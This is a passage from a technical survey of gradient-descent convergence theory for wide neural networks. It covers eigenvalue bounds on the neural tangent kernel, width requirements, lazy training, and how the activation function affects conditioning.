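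Du and colleagues prove that λ, the smallest eigenvalue of K∞ for the whole training set, is positive if no two inputs point in the same or opposite directions. If λ were zero, some combination of the gradients would vanish. There would then be coefficients cᵢ, not all zero, such that the sum of cᵢxᵢ over all inputs on which w is active is zero for almost every w. Since no other input is parallel to x₁, some w is perpendicular to x₁ but to no other input. Moving this w slightly across the boundary adds or removes only the term c₁x₁, so c₁ must be zero. The same argument shows that every other coefficient is zero, so λ must be positive.

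This proves that λ is positive but does not show how large it is, and λ can be very small. Xie and colleagues estimated K∞ for 3,000 random inputs with nonnegative coordinates and found a smallest eigenvalue of 0.0004 in four dimensions and 0.0072 in seven.

### Why ReLU needs a different argument

If φ had a bounded second derivative, the Jacobian of this network would have a Lipschitz constant L of order at most √(n/m). One could then increase the width until L was small enough to apply the condition on L·r₀/σ₀² directly.

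The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. When wⱼ crosses the boundary where wⱼ · xᵢ = 0, row i of J changes by a vector of length 1/√m, however short the movement, so no finite L bounds these jumps. Du and colleagues instead use the fact that, from a random start, only a few units are close enough to a boundary to cross it. Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, had already observed that most activation patterns (which units are active on which inputs) do not change in training, and had used this in a proof for classification in two-layer networks. The proof required the width to grow as the target error shrank, so it did not guarantee for any finite width that the error would tend to zero.

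### The proof for finite width

Du and colleagues first compare K at the starting point with K∞. Each entry of K is an average of m independent bounded quantities, one per unit, so it differs from its limit by about 1/√m. The operator norm of an n-by-n matrix is at most n times its largest entry in absolute value, so m of order (n²/λ²) log(n/δ) is enough to keep the norm of the difference below λ/4 with probability 1 − δ. The smallest eigenvalue of K at the start, σ₀², is then at least 3λ/4.

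Next, suppose that every weight vector stays within a distance R of its initial value. Since xᵢ has length one, wⱼ · xᵢ changes by at most R, and unit j can switch on or off for input xᵢ only if |wⱼ · xᵢ| was at most R initially. This initial value is a standard normal variable, and the probability that it lies so close to zero is at most 2R/√(2π), about 0.8R. An entry of K involves two inputs, so it changes by at most about 1.6R on average. Adding up all n² entries gives 1.6n²R. Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean, then bounds the total change by 1.6n²R/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The choice

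R = cδλ/n²,

with a small constant c, keeps the change below λ/4. The smallest eigenvalue is then at least λ/2. This holds at once for all weights within distance R, since the count includes every unit that could switch, whether or not it does. That matters because the path of training depends on the same random weights and so cannot count as a fresh, independent choice.

While the eigenvalue stays above λ/2, the squared residual shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). The speed of a single weight vector is at most (1/√m) Σᵢ |rᵢ|, because each input contributes a vector of length at most |rᵢ|/√m. The sum of the n absolute errors is at most √n‖r‖. Integrating the exponentially falling speed over all time, one finds that no weight vector moves further than

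2√n r₀/(λ√m).

The bound on the eigenvalue and the bound on weight movement each depend on the other, but both hold throughout training if m is large enough. This is because the bound on movement shrinks as m grows, while R does not depend on m. Suppose that m is large enough for the bound on movement to be smaller than R, and that some weight vector reached distance R. Until the first time this happened, all weight vectors were within R, so the eigenvalue was at least λ/2 and no weight vector could have moved as far as R, which is a contradiction. The weights therefore never leave the region, and the residual converges to zero.

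The proof has the same structure as the argument that led to the constant 1/4. That argument's path-length bound limits only the combined movement of all the weights, but this proof must control each unit separately, so it bounds each unit's speed.

### The width requirement

The movement bound is smaller than R if m is at least a constant times n⁵r₀²/(λ⁴δ²). Each initial prediction has mean zero and variance 1/2, so r₀² is of order n on average when the labels are bounded, and another use of Markov's inequality gives n/δ. The result is

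m of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³).

The next table traces the factors.

| Step | Factor in m |
|---|---|
| R is proportional to δλ/n², and m depends on 1/R² | n⁴/(λ²δ²) |
| The sum of n absolute errors is at most √n times the residual norm | n |
| Training lasts for a time of order 1/λ | 1/λ² |
| The squared initial residual is of order n/δ | n/δ |

A width of n²/λ², up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to keep the initial kernel close to K∞, so nearly all of the required width is there to keep the kernel stable during training. Xie and colleagues found an eigenvalue of 0.0072 for 3,000 inputs in seven dimensions. With these values, n⁶/λ⁴ is about 3 × 10²⁹, before including the factor for δ. Du and colleagues deliberately used only elementary probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width, which later work did.

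They prove that gradient descent with finite steps converges at the same width. With a step size η of order λ/n², each step multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηλ/2. A unit may switch during a step, and the derivative then no longer describes its effect on the prediction. The proof therefore separates the units that cannot switch within distance R from the few that can, and treats the contribution of those few as an error term. Training both layers together adds a factor of log(m/δ) to the width but does not change the rate for gradient flow.

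Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random normal labels. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller share of activation patterns changed, and the largest movement of any weight vector was smaller. These results fit the mechanism of the proof but cannot test its width requirement. Since λ is at most 1/2, n⁶/λ⁴ is above 10¹⁹ for this sample size, far beyond what any computer can store, so the networks in the experiment converged at widths the guarantee does not cover.

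### Deep networks and separated inputs

Two groups extended the result to deep networks in November 2018. Du, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, treat H hidden layers of width m with a smooth nonlinearity such as softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). The matrix K is now a sum with one term for the weights of each layer. None of the terms has a negative eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least that of any one of them. The proof uses only the term for the last hidden layer. Let λ now stand for the smallest eigenvalue of the limit of this term, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For a fully connected network the required width is of order

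2^(O(H)) n⁴/λ⁴,

apart from terms of lower order in n and 1/λ. With one hidden layer this is n⁴ instead of n⁶, an improvement that Du, Lee and colleagues attribute to the smooth nonlinearity.

The exponential factor arises because the analysis allows each layer to multiply an error from the layer below by a constant. Over H layers, an initial error may grow by a factor of 2^(O(H)), and the first layer must be wide enough to make up for this. In a residual network, each layer adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it. If the correction has size proportional to 1/H, an error grows by at most a factor of 1 + O(1/H) per layer, and so by at most a constant factor over all H layers. The required width is then about n⁴H², ignoring its dependence on the data. Du, Lee and colleagues caution that the exponential factor for fully connected networks comes from their method of proof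 and may be avoidable.

In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved convergence for ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in both the number of training examples n and the depth H, but the powers are enormous. According to Du, Lee and colleagues, the required width grows like n³⁰H³⁰ and also increases logarithmically as the target error shrinks.

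In a deep network it is no longer easy to bound the movement of every unit separately, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the number of sign changes using the total movement of a layer. Suppose the m inputs to the units of a layer form a vector of length about one, with entries of size about 1/√m, and training moves this vector by a distance ω. About sm units have entries smaller than s/√m, and a small movement may change their sign. Any other unit must move by at least s/√m to change sign, and since the total movement is ω, at most ω²m/s² units can do so. The two counts are equal when s = ω^(2/3), so at most about mω^(2/3) units change sign, up to factors that depend on depth. When ω is small, most patterns again stay the same.

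They use this count to show that the squared gradient norm is at least a constant multiple of the loss near the starting point, which is Polyak's inequality again. The gradient of a ReLU network's loss is not Lipschitz, so they also needed a substitute for the usual estimate of how much a gradient step lowers the loss. Their substitute, which they call semi-smoothness, adds an error term that is proportional to the length of the step and is small enough when the network is wide.

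They also make a different assumption about the data, namely that the inputs have length one and any two are at least some fixed distance apart. The required width depends on this distance instead of on an eigenvalue λ. Li and Liang had assumed data from well-separated groups in the two-layer case. It is hard to give an explicit width without some assumption of this kind, because the smallest eigenvalue of K∞ cannot exceed that of the 2-by-2 matrix for any two inputs. For a two-layer ReLU network, the latter is roughly ψ/(2π) when the angle ψ between them is small. A single pair of nearly identical inputs therefore makes λ small, however well the other inputs are spread. The distance between inputs is also much easier to check than an eigenvalue of an n-by-n matrix, and later work derived lower bounds on λ from it.

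## A general theorem for differentiable models, 2018 to 2021

The first proofs for wide networks rely on details such as activation patterns and the movement of single units, but they all show that σ_min stays away from zero near the starting point and that training converges before the parameters can leave this neighbourhood. In December 2018, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved a theorem of this kind for any model with a differentiable output, not only neural networks. It covers gradient descent with finite steps and compares gradient descent's solution with the exact fit nearest to θ₀.

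### Bounds that hold throughout a ball

The first assumption is that the singular values of J lie between two positive numbers, σ and β, at every point of the ball of radius 4r₀/σ around θ₀. Because σ is a lower bound for the whole ball, it is at most σ₀ and usually smaller. A smaller σ is easier to guarantee at each point, but it also enlarges the ball where the bounds must hold.

The second assumption limits how much J varies inside the ball. Either any two values of J in the ball differ by at most σ²/(2β) in operator norm, or J is Lipschitz there with constant L. In the first case the step size η can be anything up to 1/(2β²). In the second case it must also be at most σ²/(2β²Lr₀).

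Gradient descent then satisfies three bounds. After N steps,

‖r‖² ≤ (1 − ησ²/2)^N r₀².

At every step,

‖r‖ + (σ/4)‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r₀,

and the total length of all steps is at most 4r₀/σ.

The Lipschitz version puts no upper limit on L, because a large L only means that gradient descent must take smaller steps. The second section needed a small L to extend the bound on σ_min from θ₀ to other points, whereas this version assumes the bound at those points.

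A single step shows where the factor 4 comes from. Let J̄ be the average of J along the segment between the old and the new parameters. The step changes the residual from r to (I − ηJ̄Jᵀ)r. If J were constant, the matrix I − ηJ̄Jᵀ would be the I − ηK of the linear model. Either version of the second assumption keeps J̄ close enough to J that rᵀJ̄Jᵀr is at least half of ‖Jᵀr‖². Expanding the square of the new residual then shows that ‖r‖² falls by at least (η/2)‖Jᵀr‖². Since ‖Jᵀr‖ is at least σ‖r‖, the geometric rate follows.

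At each step, the norm ‖r‖ falls by at least (η/4)‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖, which is at least σ/4 times the step length η‖Jᵀr‖. The residual norm therefore falls by at least σ/4 per unit of path length, and the path ends before it reaches the edge of the ball. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi express this with a potential that never increases, the residual norm plus σ/4 times the path length so far. For gradient flow, the factor is σ instead of σ/4. Their more general theorem comes arbitrarily close to σ, and the ball shrinks towards radius r₀/σ, but the steps must then be small, so convergence takes more of them.

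They also prove a version for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step. Here the potential can rise, since a step that reduces the error on one example may increase it on others. They instead track the average distance from the parameters to several points around θ₀ and bound the probability that the parameters ever leave a ball of radius νr₀/σ, where ν is at least 3. This probability is at most (4/ν)(β/σ)^(1/p), or about 4/ν when p is large. Unlike the usual probability bounds for such random sums, this argument does not require tiny steps. Apart from factors of β/σ, n stochastic steps reduce the error by about as much as one full gradient step.

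### The distance to the nearest exact fit

No parameter change of length s inside the ball can change the predictions by more than βs. Every θ in the ball therefore satisfies

‖r(θ)‖ + β‖θ − θ₀‖ ≥ r₀,

and no exact fit lies nearer to θ₀ than r₀/β. Gradient descent with small steps travels at most about r₀/σ. Its solution is therefore at most about β/σ times as far from θ₀ as the nearest exact fit, or 4β/σ times with the larger steps of the main theorem.

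Gradient descent ends "near" the closest solution only in this sense. The bound compares two distances from θ₀, so the two solutions may lie in different directions and need not be close to each other. The factor can also be large. For the two nearly parallel gradients in the first section, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is 14.1.

A model that Whittle and colleagues use to study regularisation shows how loose the bound can be. It has two parameters and one example, with f(θ) = θ₁θ₂ and label 1. Suppose training starts at (2, 0), so r₀ = 1. The only singular value of J at θ is the length of θ, which lies between 1 and 3 in the ball of radius 1 around the start. With σ = 1 and β = 3, every exact fit is at least 1/3 from the start, and gradient flow moves at most 1. Gradient flow keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant, so one can compute where it ends.

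| Point | Parameters | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest exact fit | (2.107, 0.475) | 0.4865 |
| End of gradient flow | (2.058, 0.486) | 0.4893 |

Gradient flow misses the nearest solution, but it travels less than 1% further than necessary, where the theorem allows three times as far.

The path can also be much more direct than the general bound suggests. In a linear model, gradient flow moves steadily towards its final value along each singular direction, so with two examples the path is at most √2 times as long as the straight line, even when β/σ is 14.1. *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas, 2019) studies path length for several classes of functions. It proves that for quadratic losses the path is longer than the distance to the nearest minimiser by a factor of order √(log κ) at most, or √p if that is smaller. Here κ is the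 condition number of the loss, which for least squares is (σ_max/σ_min)². Directions with similar singular values move at the same time and so add little extra length, and the number of clearly different speeds grows only like log κ.

For general functions that satisfy Polyak's inequality, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved an upper bound with a factor of order κ, which Gupta and colleagues improve to √κ. Gupta and colleagues also construct functions for which the factor is at least about κ^(1/4), if there are enough parameters. The logarithmic bound is therefore specific to quadratic losses, and the training path of a nonlinear model can be much longer than the direct route.

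The upper and lower bounds confine training to a region between two straight lines in a plot of residual against distance from θ₀. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi made such plots for LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on squared error to recognise handwritten digits. They trained it 20 times each with 500 and 5,000 images, using Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size of each parameter. In both cases, the residual at first fell linearly with distance, and then the curves levelled off, most clearly for the output layer and for the larger sample. When the residual reached a fifth of its initial value, the output layer had moved by about 0.25 of its initial norm with 500 images and 0.5 with 5,000.

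The larger movement fits the theory, since r₀ grows like √n and additional examples can only lower σ_min and raise σ_max. But the experiment recorded distances and errors, not singular values, so it does not show that the theorem's conditions held. Adam also follows a different path from the gradient descent in the theorem.

### Models with a bound at every point

For some models, the structure of J gives a lower bound on σ_min that does not involve L. One example is f(x; θ) = φ(x · θ), where the slope of φ always lies between γ > 0 and Γ. The Jacobian is the matrix X of inputs with row i multiplied by φ′(xᵢ · θ), so its smallest singular value is at least γ times that of X at every θ. Gradient descent then converges from any starting point. It reaches the exact fit nearest to that point, because the exact fits form a flat set, as in linear regression, and the steps stay in the span of the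 inputs.

The same reasoning covers a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights v with ‖v‖ = 1. For any vector u of length one,

‖Jᵀu‖² = Σⱼ vⱼ² ‖Σᵢ uᵢ φ′(wⱼ · xᵢ) xᵢ‖² ≥ γ² σ_min(X)².

If φ also has a bounded second derivative, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi obtain convergence from any initial weights and at any width m, even with a single hidden unit. The result requires σ_min(X) to be positive, which is possible only if n ≤ d. The inputs are then linearly independent, so linear regression could also fit the labels exactly. The result also requires γ to be positive, which excludes ReLU, though adding a small linear term to ReLU would make its slope positive everywhere. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi acknowledge a huge gap between this result and practice, where md of order n seems to be enough.

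Their third example is a model that needs only a constant number of parameters per training point. The model is f(X; Θ) = trace(ΘᵀXΘ), where the input X is a d-by-d matrix with independent normal entries and Θ is a d-by-k matrix of parameters. With a suitable initial scale, which grows with the size of the labels, gradient descent fits arbitrary labels if the number of training points n is below a small constant times dk. This is optimal up to a constant factor, since a model with dk parameters cannot fit more than dk arbitrary labels.

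Researchers still use bounds over a region. Whittle and colleagues assume that positive constants bound the singular values of J from below and above, both near the set of exact fits and along the whole path of gradient flow. This implies exponential convergence, even if J changes a lot. They checked the assumption numerically along training paths, but this check cannot predict convergence before training.

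### The condition at the starting point

If the ball is small enough, σ₀ and L give a lower bound on σ_min throughout it. With σ = σ₀/2, the ball in the main theorem has radius 8r₀/σ₀, and J changes by at most 8Lr₀/σ₀ inside it. The smallest singular value therefore stays at or above σ₀/2 if L·r₀ is at most σ₀²/16. With the smaller radius r₀/σ, the limit on L·r₀ is σ₀²/4, as in the second section.

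Bartlett and colleagues use this limit in a theorem on gradient flow. Under the condition

L·r₀ < σ₀²/4,

the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−σ₀²t/2) and the parameters move at most 2r₀/σ₀, as before. Their theorem adds a comparison with the linearised flow, which is gradient flow on the model f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀).

Let z be the difference between the predictions of the two models on the training set, K_t the tangent kernel matrix of the nonlinear model at time t, K₀ its initial value and r̄ the residual of the linear model. Subtracting the two equations of motion gives

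dz/dt = −K_t z + (K_t − K₀) r̄.

The first term pulls the predictions together, at a rate of at least σ₀²/4. Only the second can drive them apart, and it is small because the norm of K_t − K₀ is at most 5σ_max L r₀/σ₀, with σ_max taken at θ₀. It also dies out as the linear model fits the data. Integrating the resulting difference in speed, Bartlett and colleagues find that the two parameter vectors always stay within

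180 · (L·r₀/σ₀²) · (σ_max/σ₀)² · r₀/σ₀

of each other. They give a second bound that does not shrink with L, but it is weaker than simply adding up how far each model can move, which gives 3r₀/σ₀. The theorem therefore says something about closeness only if L·r₀/σ₀² is below (σ₀/σ_max)²/60. This can be far stricter than the 1/4 needed for convergence, so a model may satisfy the convergence condition without any guarantee that it behaves like its linear approximation.

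The constant 180 is much larger than necessary in simple cases. For the one-parameter model θ − Lθ²/2 from the second section, with L·r₀/σ₀² = 0.01, the end points of the two flows differ by 0.5% of r₀/σ₀, whereas the bound is 180%.

The same quantities bound the difference between the two models on new inputs, averaged over the input distribution. The bound also depends on the size and Lipschitz constant of the derivative of the whole function f, because two models can agree on the training set and still differ elsewhere.

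### The output scale

Chizat and colleagues approached the lazy regime from a different question: when does the loss fall substantially before J has changed much? Consider a short gradient step. The relative decrease of the loss is about η‖∇ℓ‖²/ℓ, and the relative change of J is at most η‖∇ℓ‖L/σ_max, if L stands for the norm of the second derivative at θ₀. Training is lazy if the first is much larger than the second. For squared error, they replace ‖∇ℓ‖ by σ_max r₀, which is accurate if the residual points mainly in the direction with the largest singular value. The criterion is then that

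L·r₀/σ_max²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying this number by (σ_max/σ₀)² gives the ratio in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

For the two nearly parallel gradients, σ_max² is 1.99 and σ₀² is 0.01. If L·r₀ = 0.02, the criterion of Chizat and colleagues is about 0.01, which suggests lazy training. But L·r₀/σ₀² is 2, eight times the limit for guaranteed convergence.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Chizat and colleagues prove that after a time equivalent to N gradient steps of size 1/σ_max², the predictions of the nonlinear and linearised models differ by at most N² times the criterion, relative to r₀. The constants in this theorem's criterion are bounds over a ball around θ₀, and the result needs no lower bound on σ₀. In the example, the theorem limits the difference to about 25% of r₀ after five steps and is too weak to be useful after ten, while the linear model takes over 900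 steps to remove 99% of the residual (1, −1). Chizat and colleagues consider such a bound informative for large, badly conditioned problems, where training usually stops long before convergence.

Their theorem for unlimited time does require σ₀ to be positive. The following table compares the results for squared error when the initial output is zero. All constants refer to the model after any scaling of its output.

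| Result | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Chizat and colleagues, limited time | N²·L·r₀/σ_max² small | Predictions close to those of the linearised model for about N steps |
| Chizat and colleagues, unlimited time | (L·r₀/σ₀²)·(σ_max/σ₀) < 1/32 | Exponential convergence to an exact fit |
| Bartlett and colleagues | L·r₀/σ₀² < 1/4 | Exponential convergence to an exact fit, movement at most 2r₀/σ₀ |

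As the first section showed, multiplying the output by α divides the ratio L·r₀/σ₀² by α if the initial output is zero. Since r₀ is then the norm of the labels, ‖y‖, the last condition in the table becomes, with L and σ₀ > 0 taken before the scaling,

α > 4L‖y‖/σ₀².

Every sufficiently large α satisfies it. The parameters then move at most 2‖y‖/(ασ₀), so J has less and less opportunity to change.

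If the initial output f(θ₀) is not zero, the ratio levels off at L‖f(θ₀)‖/σ₀² as α grows, so a large α gives a guarantee only if this limit is below 1/4. One remedy that works for every model is to train f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀) instead, which makes the initial output zero and leaves J unchanged. Chizat and colleagues used it for convolutional networks.

The size of the initial weights often sets the scale implicitly. If multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by c^q, as in a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trainable (q = 2), then starting from weights c times as large has the same effect on the criterion as choosing α = c^q. Such networks become lazier as the variance of their initial weights grows, provided that the initial output stays bounded.

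### Width and sample size for a two-layer network

To apply the theorem, one has to estimate σ₀, r₀ and L. Bartlett and colleagues do this for the network

f(x; θ) = (α/√m) Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ · x),

with fixed signs bⱼ, half of them positive, and trainable weight vectors wⱼ. The initial vectors are uniform on the unit sphere, either all independent or in identical pairs with opposite signs, which makes the initial output zero. The inputs are independent standard normal vectors in d dimensions, so their length is about √d. The labels are independent, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution of fixed variance.

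The function φ must have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. It must also have nonzero coefficients up to some degree q in its expansion in Hermite polynomials, a family with one polynomial of each degree, orthogonal under the normal distribution. The sample size may then be as large as d^q. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, for φ(z) = z², the entries of every gradient are linear combinations of the d(d + 1)/2 products of two input coordinates, so the gradients are linearly dependent at any width when there are more examples than products. The condition on the coefficients also excludes odd functions such as tanh, whose coefficients of even degree are zero.

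If n is at least d and md is at least a constant times n log n, then with probability close to one the three quantities have the following sizes.

Row i of J has length of order α‖xᵢ‖, which is about α√d. The smallest singular value σ₀ cannot exceed the length of any row, so its order is at most α√d. Bartlett and colleagues show that it reaches this order under the assumptions above.

The labels contribute about √n to the initial residual r₀. With independent weight vectors, each initial prediction is of order α, so r₀ is of order (1 + α)√n. With paired vectors, r₀ is of order √n.

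**Lipschitz constant.** If wⱼ moves by δⱼ, then φ′(wⱼ · xᵢ) changes by at most a constant times |δⱼ · xᵢ|. For a vector u of length one, the change in Jᵀu therefore has squared length at most a constant times

(α²/m) ‖X‖² Σⱼ Σᵢ uᵢ² (δⱼ · xᵢ)²,

where ‖X‖ is the operator norm of the matrix of inputs. The double sum is at most the largest ‖xᵢ‖² times the squared length of the whole parameter change. Hence L is at most of order α‖X‖ maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖/√m. For normal inputs, ‖X‖ is of order √n + √d, which is of order √n for n ≥ d, so L is at most of order α√(dn/m).

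With paired weights, inserting the three estimates gives

L·r₀/σ₀² ≈ α√(dn/m) · √n / (α²d) = n/(α√(md)),

up to a constant. With independent weights there is an additional factor of 1 + α. When α is of order one, both versions satisfy the condition if

md is much larger than n².

This guarantee therefore requires the number of parameters p = md to grow like the square of the sample size, so having more parameters than examples is not enough. The requirement is still much weaker than the width of order n⁶/λ⁴ in the first proof by Du and colleagues, but the assumptions differ. Their result covers ReLU and any unit-length inputs, no two of which are parallel, while this one needs a smooth φ and normally distributed inputs, for which the gradients are well separated.

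With paired weights, a larger α reduces the requirement until only md ≥ Cn log n remains, for some constant C. With independent weights, the factor (1 + α)/α approaches 1 as α grows, so the required order stays at n². The table gives the resulting widths for n = 10,000 and d = 100, omitting constants.

| Aim | Requirement | Order of the width m |
|---|---|---|
| As many parameters as examples | md = n | 100 |
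| Guaranteed exact fit, paired weights, very large α | md above n log n | 1,000 |
| Guaranteed exact fit, α of order one | md above n² | 1,000,000 |
| Predictions on new inputs close to the linearised model, α of order one | m above n⁵/d⁴ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The gap between the last two rows comes from the powers of σ_max/σ₀ in the comparison with the linearised flow. This ratio is of order √(n/d), or 10 in the example. Bartlett and colleagues do not expect the requirement in the last row to be tight, so a network of intermediate width may well behave like a linear model too.

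The theorem also limits how far the weights move relative to their initial norm of √m. For α of order one, this limit is of order √(n/(md)). At a width of one million, the hidden weights in the example would change by at most about 1%, again ignoring constants, even though the network fits 10,000 arbitrary labels exactly.

In this calculation L is a single constant for the whole parameter space, because only the hidden weights change. When the output weights vⱼ are trained too, the rate at which J changes grows with them, because the derivative with respect to wⱼ contains vⱼ as a factor. *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia* (2025), which treats the recovery of signals from indirect measurements, bounds L for such a network on a ball of radius ρ around the start. The bound still falls as 1/√m but increases linearly with ρ, so ρ and m must be chosen together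 in the proof.

Lyu proves a related result for two-layer networks that satisfy linear constraints, such as differential equations, with all parameters trained. If the limiting kernel is positive definite and the network is wide enough, the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above half its limiting value throughout training and the loss decreases geometrically. In 770 training runs on eleven sets of constraints, the loss always fell, and at every width above 16 the eigenvalue stayed above half its reference value at all checkpoints. The theorem requires a width more than twelve orders of magnitude larger than any in these runs, so the experiments support the mechanism of the proof, a kernel that stays well away from singular, at widths where the proof does not apply.

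## What makes the smallest singular value positive, 2019 to 2026

All the convergence conditions so far require σ₀ to be positive, and their guarantees are weak when it is tiny. In a wide random network, σ₀² is close to λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel K∞. Du and colleagues had shown that λ is positive for two-layer ReLU networks if no two inputs are parallel, but their argument does not show how large it is. Estimating λ requires knowing how K∞ depends on the angles between the inputs and on the activation function φ.

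### The kernel as a sum of powers

Take the network with one hidden layer, output factor 1/√m, random output signs, standard normal weights and inputs of length one, and train only the hidden weights. Write ρ for the inner product xᵢ · xⱼ. The limiting kernel is

K∞ᵢⱼ = ρ E[φ′(u)φ′(v)],

where u and v are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Hermite polynomials make the expectation easy to compute. There is one for each degree, beginning with h₀ = 1, h₁ = u and h₂ = (u² − 1)/√2, and they satisfy

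E[h_k(u) h_l(v)] = ρ^k if k = l, and 0 otherwise.

If φ′ = c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, all the mixed terms vanish and

K∞ᵢⱼ = c₀²ρ + c₁²ρ² + c₂²ρ³ + …

So K∞ is a weighted sum of entrywise powers of the Gram matrix G, the matrix of inner products between inputs. Let G^(k) be G with every entry raised to the power k. It has no negative eigenvalues, because (xᵢ · xⱼ)^k is the inner product of two vectors, one listing all products of k coordinates of xᵢ and the other the same products for xⱼ. The smallest eigenvalue of the sum is therefore at least the weighted sum of the smallest eigenvalues of the powers.

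The diagonal entries of G^(k) are always one. If no two inputs are parallel, the other entries are below one in absolute value and shrink towards zero as k grows, so G^(k) approaches the identity matrix. If ψ is the smallest angle between the lines through any two inputs, each off-diagonal entry of G^(k) is at most cos^k ψ in absolute value, and the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − (n − 1)cos^k ψ. For small ψ, this bound exceeds 1/2 once k is above about 2 log(2n)/ψ², so λ is at least half the total weight of the powers beyond that point. This weight is positive for every φ that is not a polynomial, and its size depends on how fast the coefficients c_k decrease.

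### Two inputs at a small angle

For two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), the smaller eigenvalue of G^(k) is 1 − cos^k(0.1). It is 0.005 for k = 1, 0.05 for k = 10, 0.39 for k = 100 and 0.99 for k = 1,000. K∞ separates these inputs well only if it gives substantial weight to powers in the hundreds.

For ReLU, expanding the kernel formula from the third section gives

K∞ = G/4 + (1/2π)(G^(2) + G^(4)/6 + 3G^(6)/40 + …).

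The weights decrease only like k^(−3/2), and powers above 100 contribute about 2.5% of each diagonal entry. Opposite inputs count as parallel because every power in the expansion except the first is even, and even powers have the same value for xⱼ and −xⱼ. If the data contain more than d pairs of opposite inputs, K∞ is singular.

For comparison, the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve similar to tanh, also has a kernel with a simple formula, K∞ᵢⱼ = 4ρ/(π√(9 − 4ρ²)). Its weights decrease geometrically, and the powers above 100 make up less than 10⁻¹⁸ of the total. The table gives the smaller eigenvalue for two inputs, divided by the diagonal entry.

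| Angle in radians | φ(z) = z | erf | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0089 | 0.037 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.0032 |

Reducing the angle ψ by a factor of ten reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 for erf but only about 11 for ReLU. With a smooth φ, the two gradients differ by an amount proportional to ψ, and the eigenvalue depends on the square of that difference. With ReLU, the eigenvalue is roughly proportional to ψ, as the third section showed, because some units are active on only one of the two inputs.

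The same expansion applies to n inputs. For ReLU, the powers above 2 log(2n)/ψ² have a total weight of order ψ/√(log n), so λ is at least a constant times ψ/√(log n) in any dimension. If the two closest inputs point in nearly the same direction, the upper bound of about ψ/(2π) from the third section also applies, so the smallest angle determines λ up to a factor of order √(log n).

### Smooth activations and activations with a kink

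In *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets*, Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal (2019) compared activation functions in this setting. They say that an activation has a kink if one of its derivatives jumps. The first derivative jumps for ReLU, and the second for ELU, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z.

Let δ be the sine of the smallest angle ψ. For ReLU, Panigrahi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of order (δ/log n)^1.5. This is smaller than the bound from summing all the powers of G because they use only a single high power. For ELU, their bound is of order δ³/(n⁸ log n), and the proof instead draws a random weight vector in two steps. The first, larger step brings the vector close to the boundary of just one input, where the derivative jumps. The second, smaller step may or may not carry it across. The contribution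 of this input then varies while those of the others hardly change, so the gradients cannot cancel for most weight vectors. The factor n⁸ probably comes from the method, because the coefficients c_k for ELU are smaller than those for ReLU by a factor of about √k, and the sum over high powers would then be of order ψ³/(log n)^1.5.

For tanh, the Hermite coefficients of φ′ decrease like exp(−√k), up to a constant in the exponent. This decay matters most when the inputs lie in a subspace of low dimension d′. The entries of G^(k) are inner products between lists of monomials of degree k in d′ variables, so the rank of G^(k) is at most the number of such monomials. If there are fewer than n monomials of degree up to q, some unit vector u satisfies G^(k)u = 0 for every k up to q. Only powers above q then contribute to uᵀK∞u. No eigenvalue of G^(k) exceeds n, so λ is at most n times the total weight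 of those powers.

For 50 inputs of length one in a plane, λ is below 2 × 10⁻⁸ with erf, wherever the inputs lie. With ReLU, λ is at least 0.0013 if the inputs are evenly spaced over a half circle.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for tanh and d′ up to order (log n)^0.75, the smallest eigenvalue is at most exp(−c n^(1/(2d′))) for some constant c > 0. The same bound applies to all but about n/d′ of the eigenvalues. The average eigenvalue is of constant order, so the matrix is very badly conditioned. In the lazy regime, gradient descent therefore fits a large part of a typical label vector extremely slowly. For polynomial activations and data in a subspace of low enough dimension, the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, as in the quadratic example of the previous section.

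One experiment with random labels used 10 or 50 evenly spaced points on a circle in ten-dimensional space and trained only the hidden layer, which had a million units. Networks with ReLU reached zero error much faster than the others, and ELU was faster than the smooth activations tanh and swish. The initial eigenvalues were also larger for ReLU and ELU, and they hardly changed during training.

Real data can be more favourable than a circle. In 10,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, Panigrahi and colleagues found many more than log n dimensions, and all distances between the rescaled images were at least about 0.1. They also proved a polynomial lower bound for tanh if d′ is at least n^γ for some constant γ > 0 and the inputs contain a little random noise. A power of about 1/γ then has enough monomials to separate n inputs, and the noise rules out the case where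 all but a few of the inputs lie in a much smaller subspace.

### More points on the same sphere

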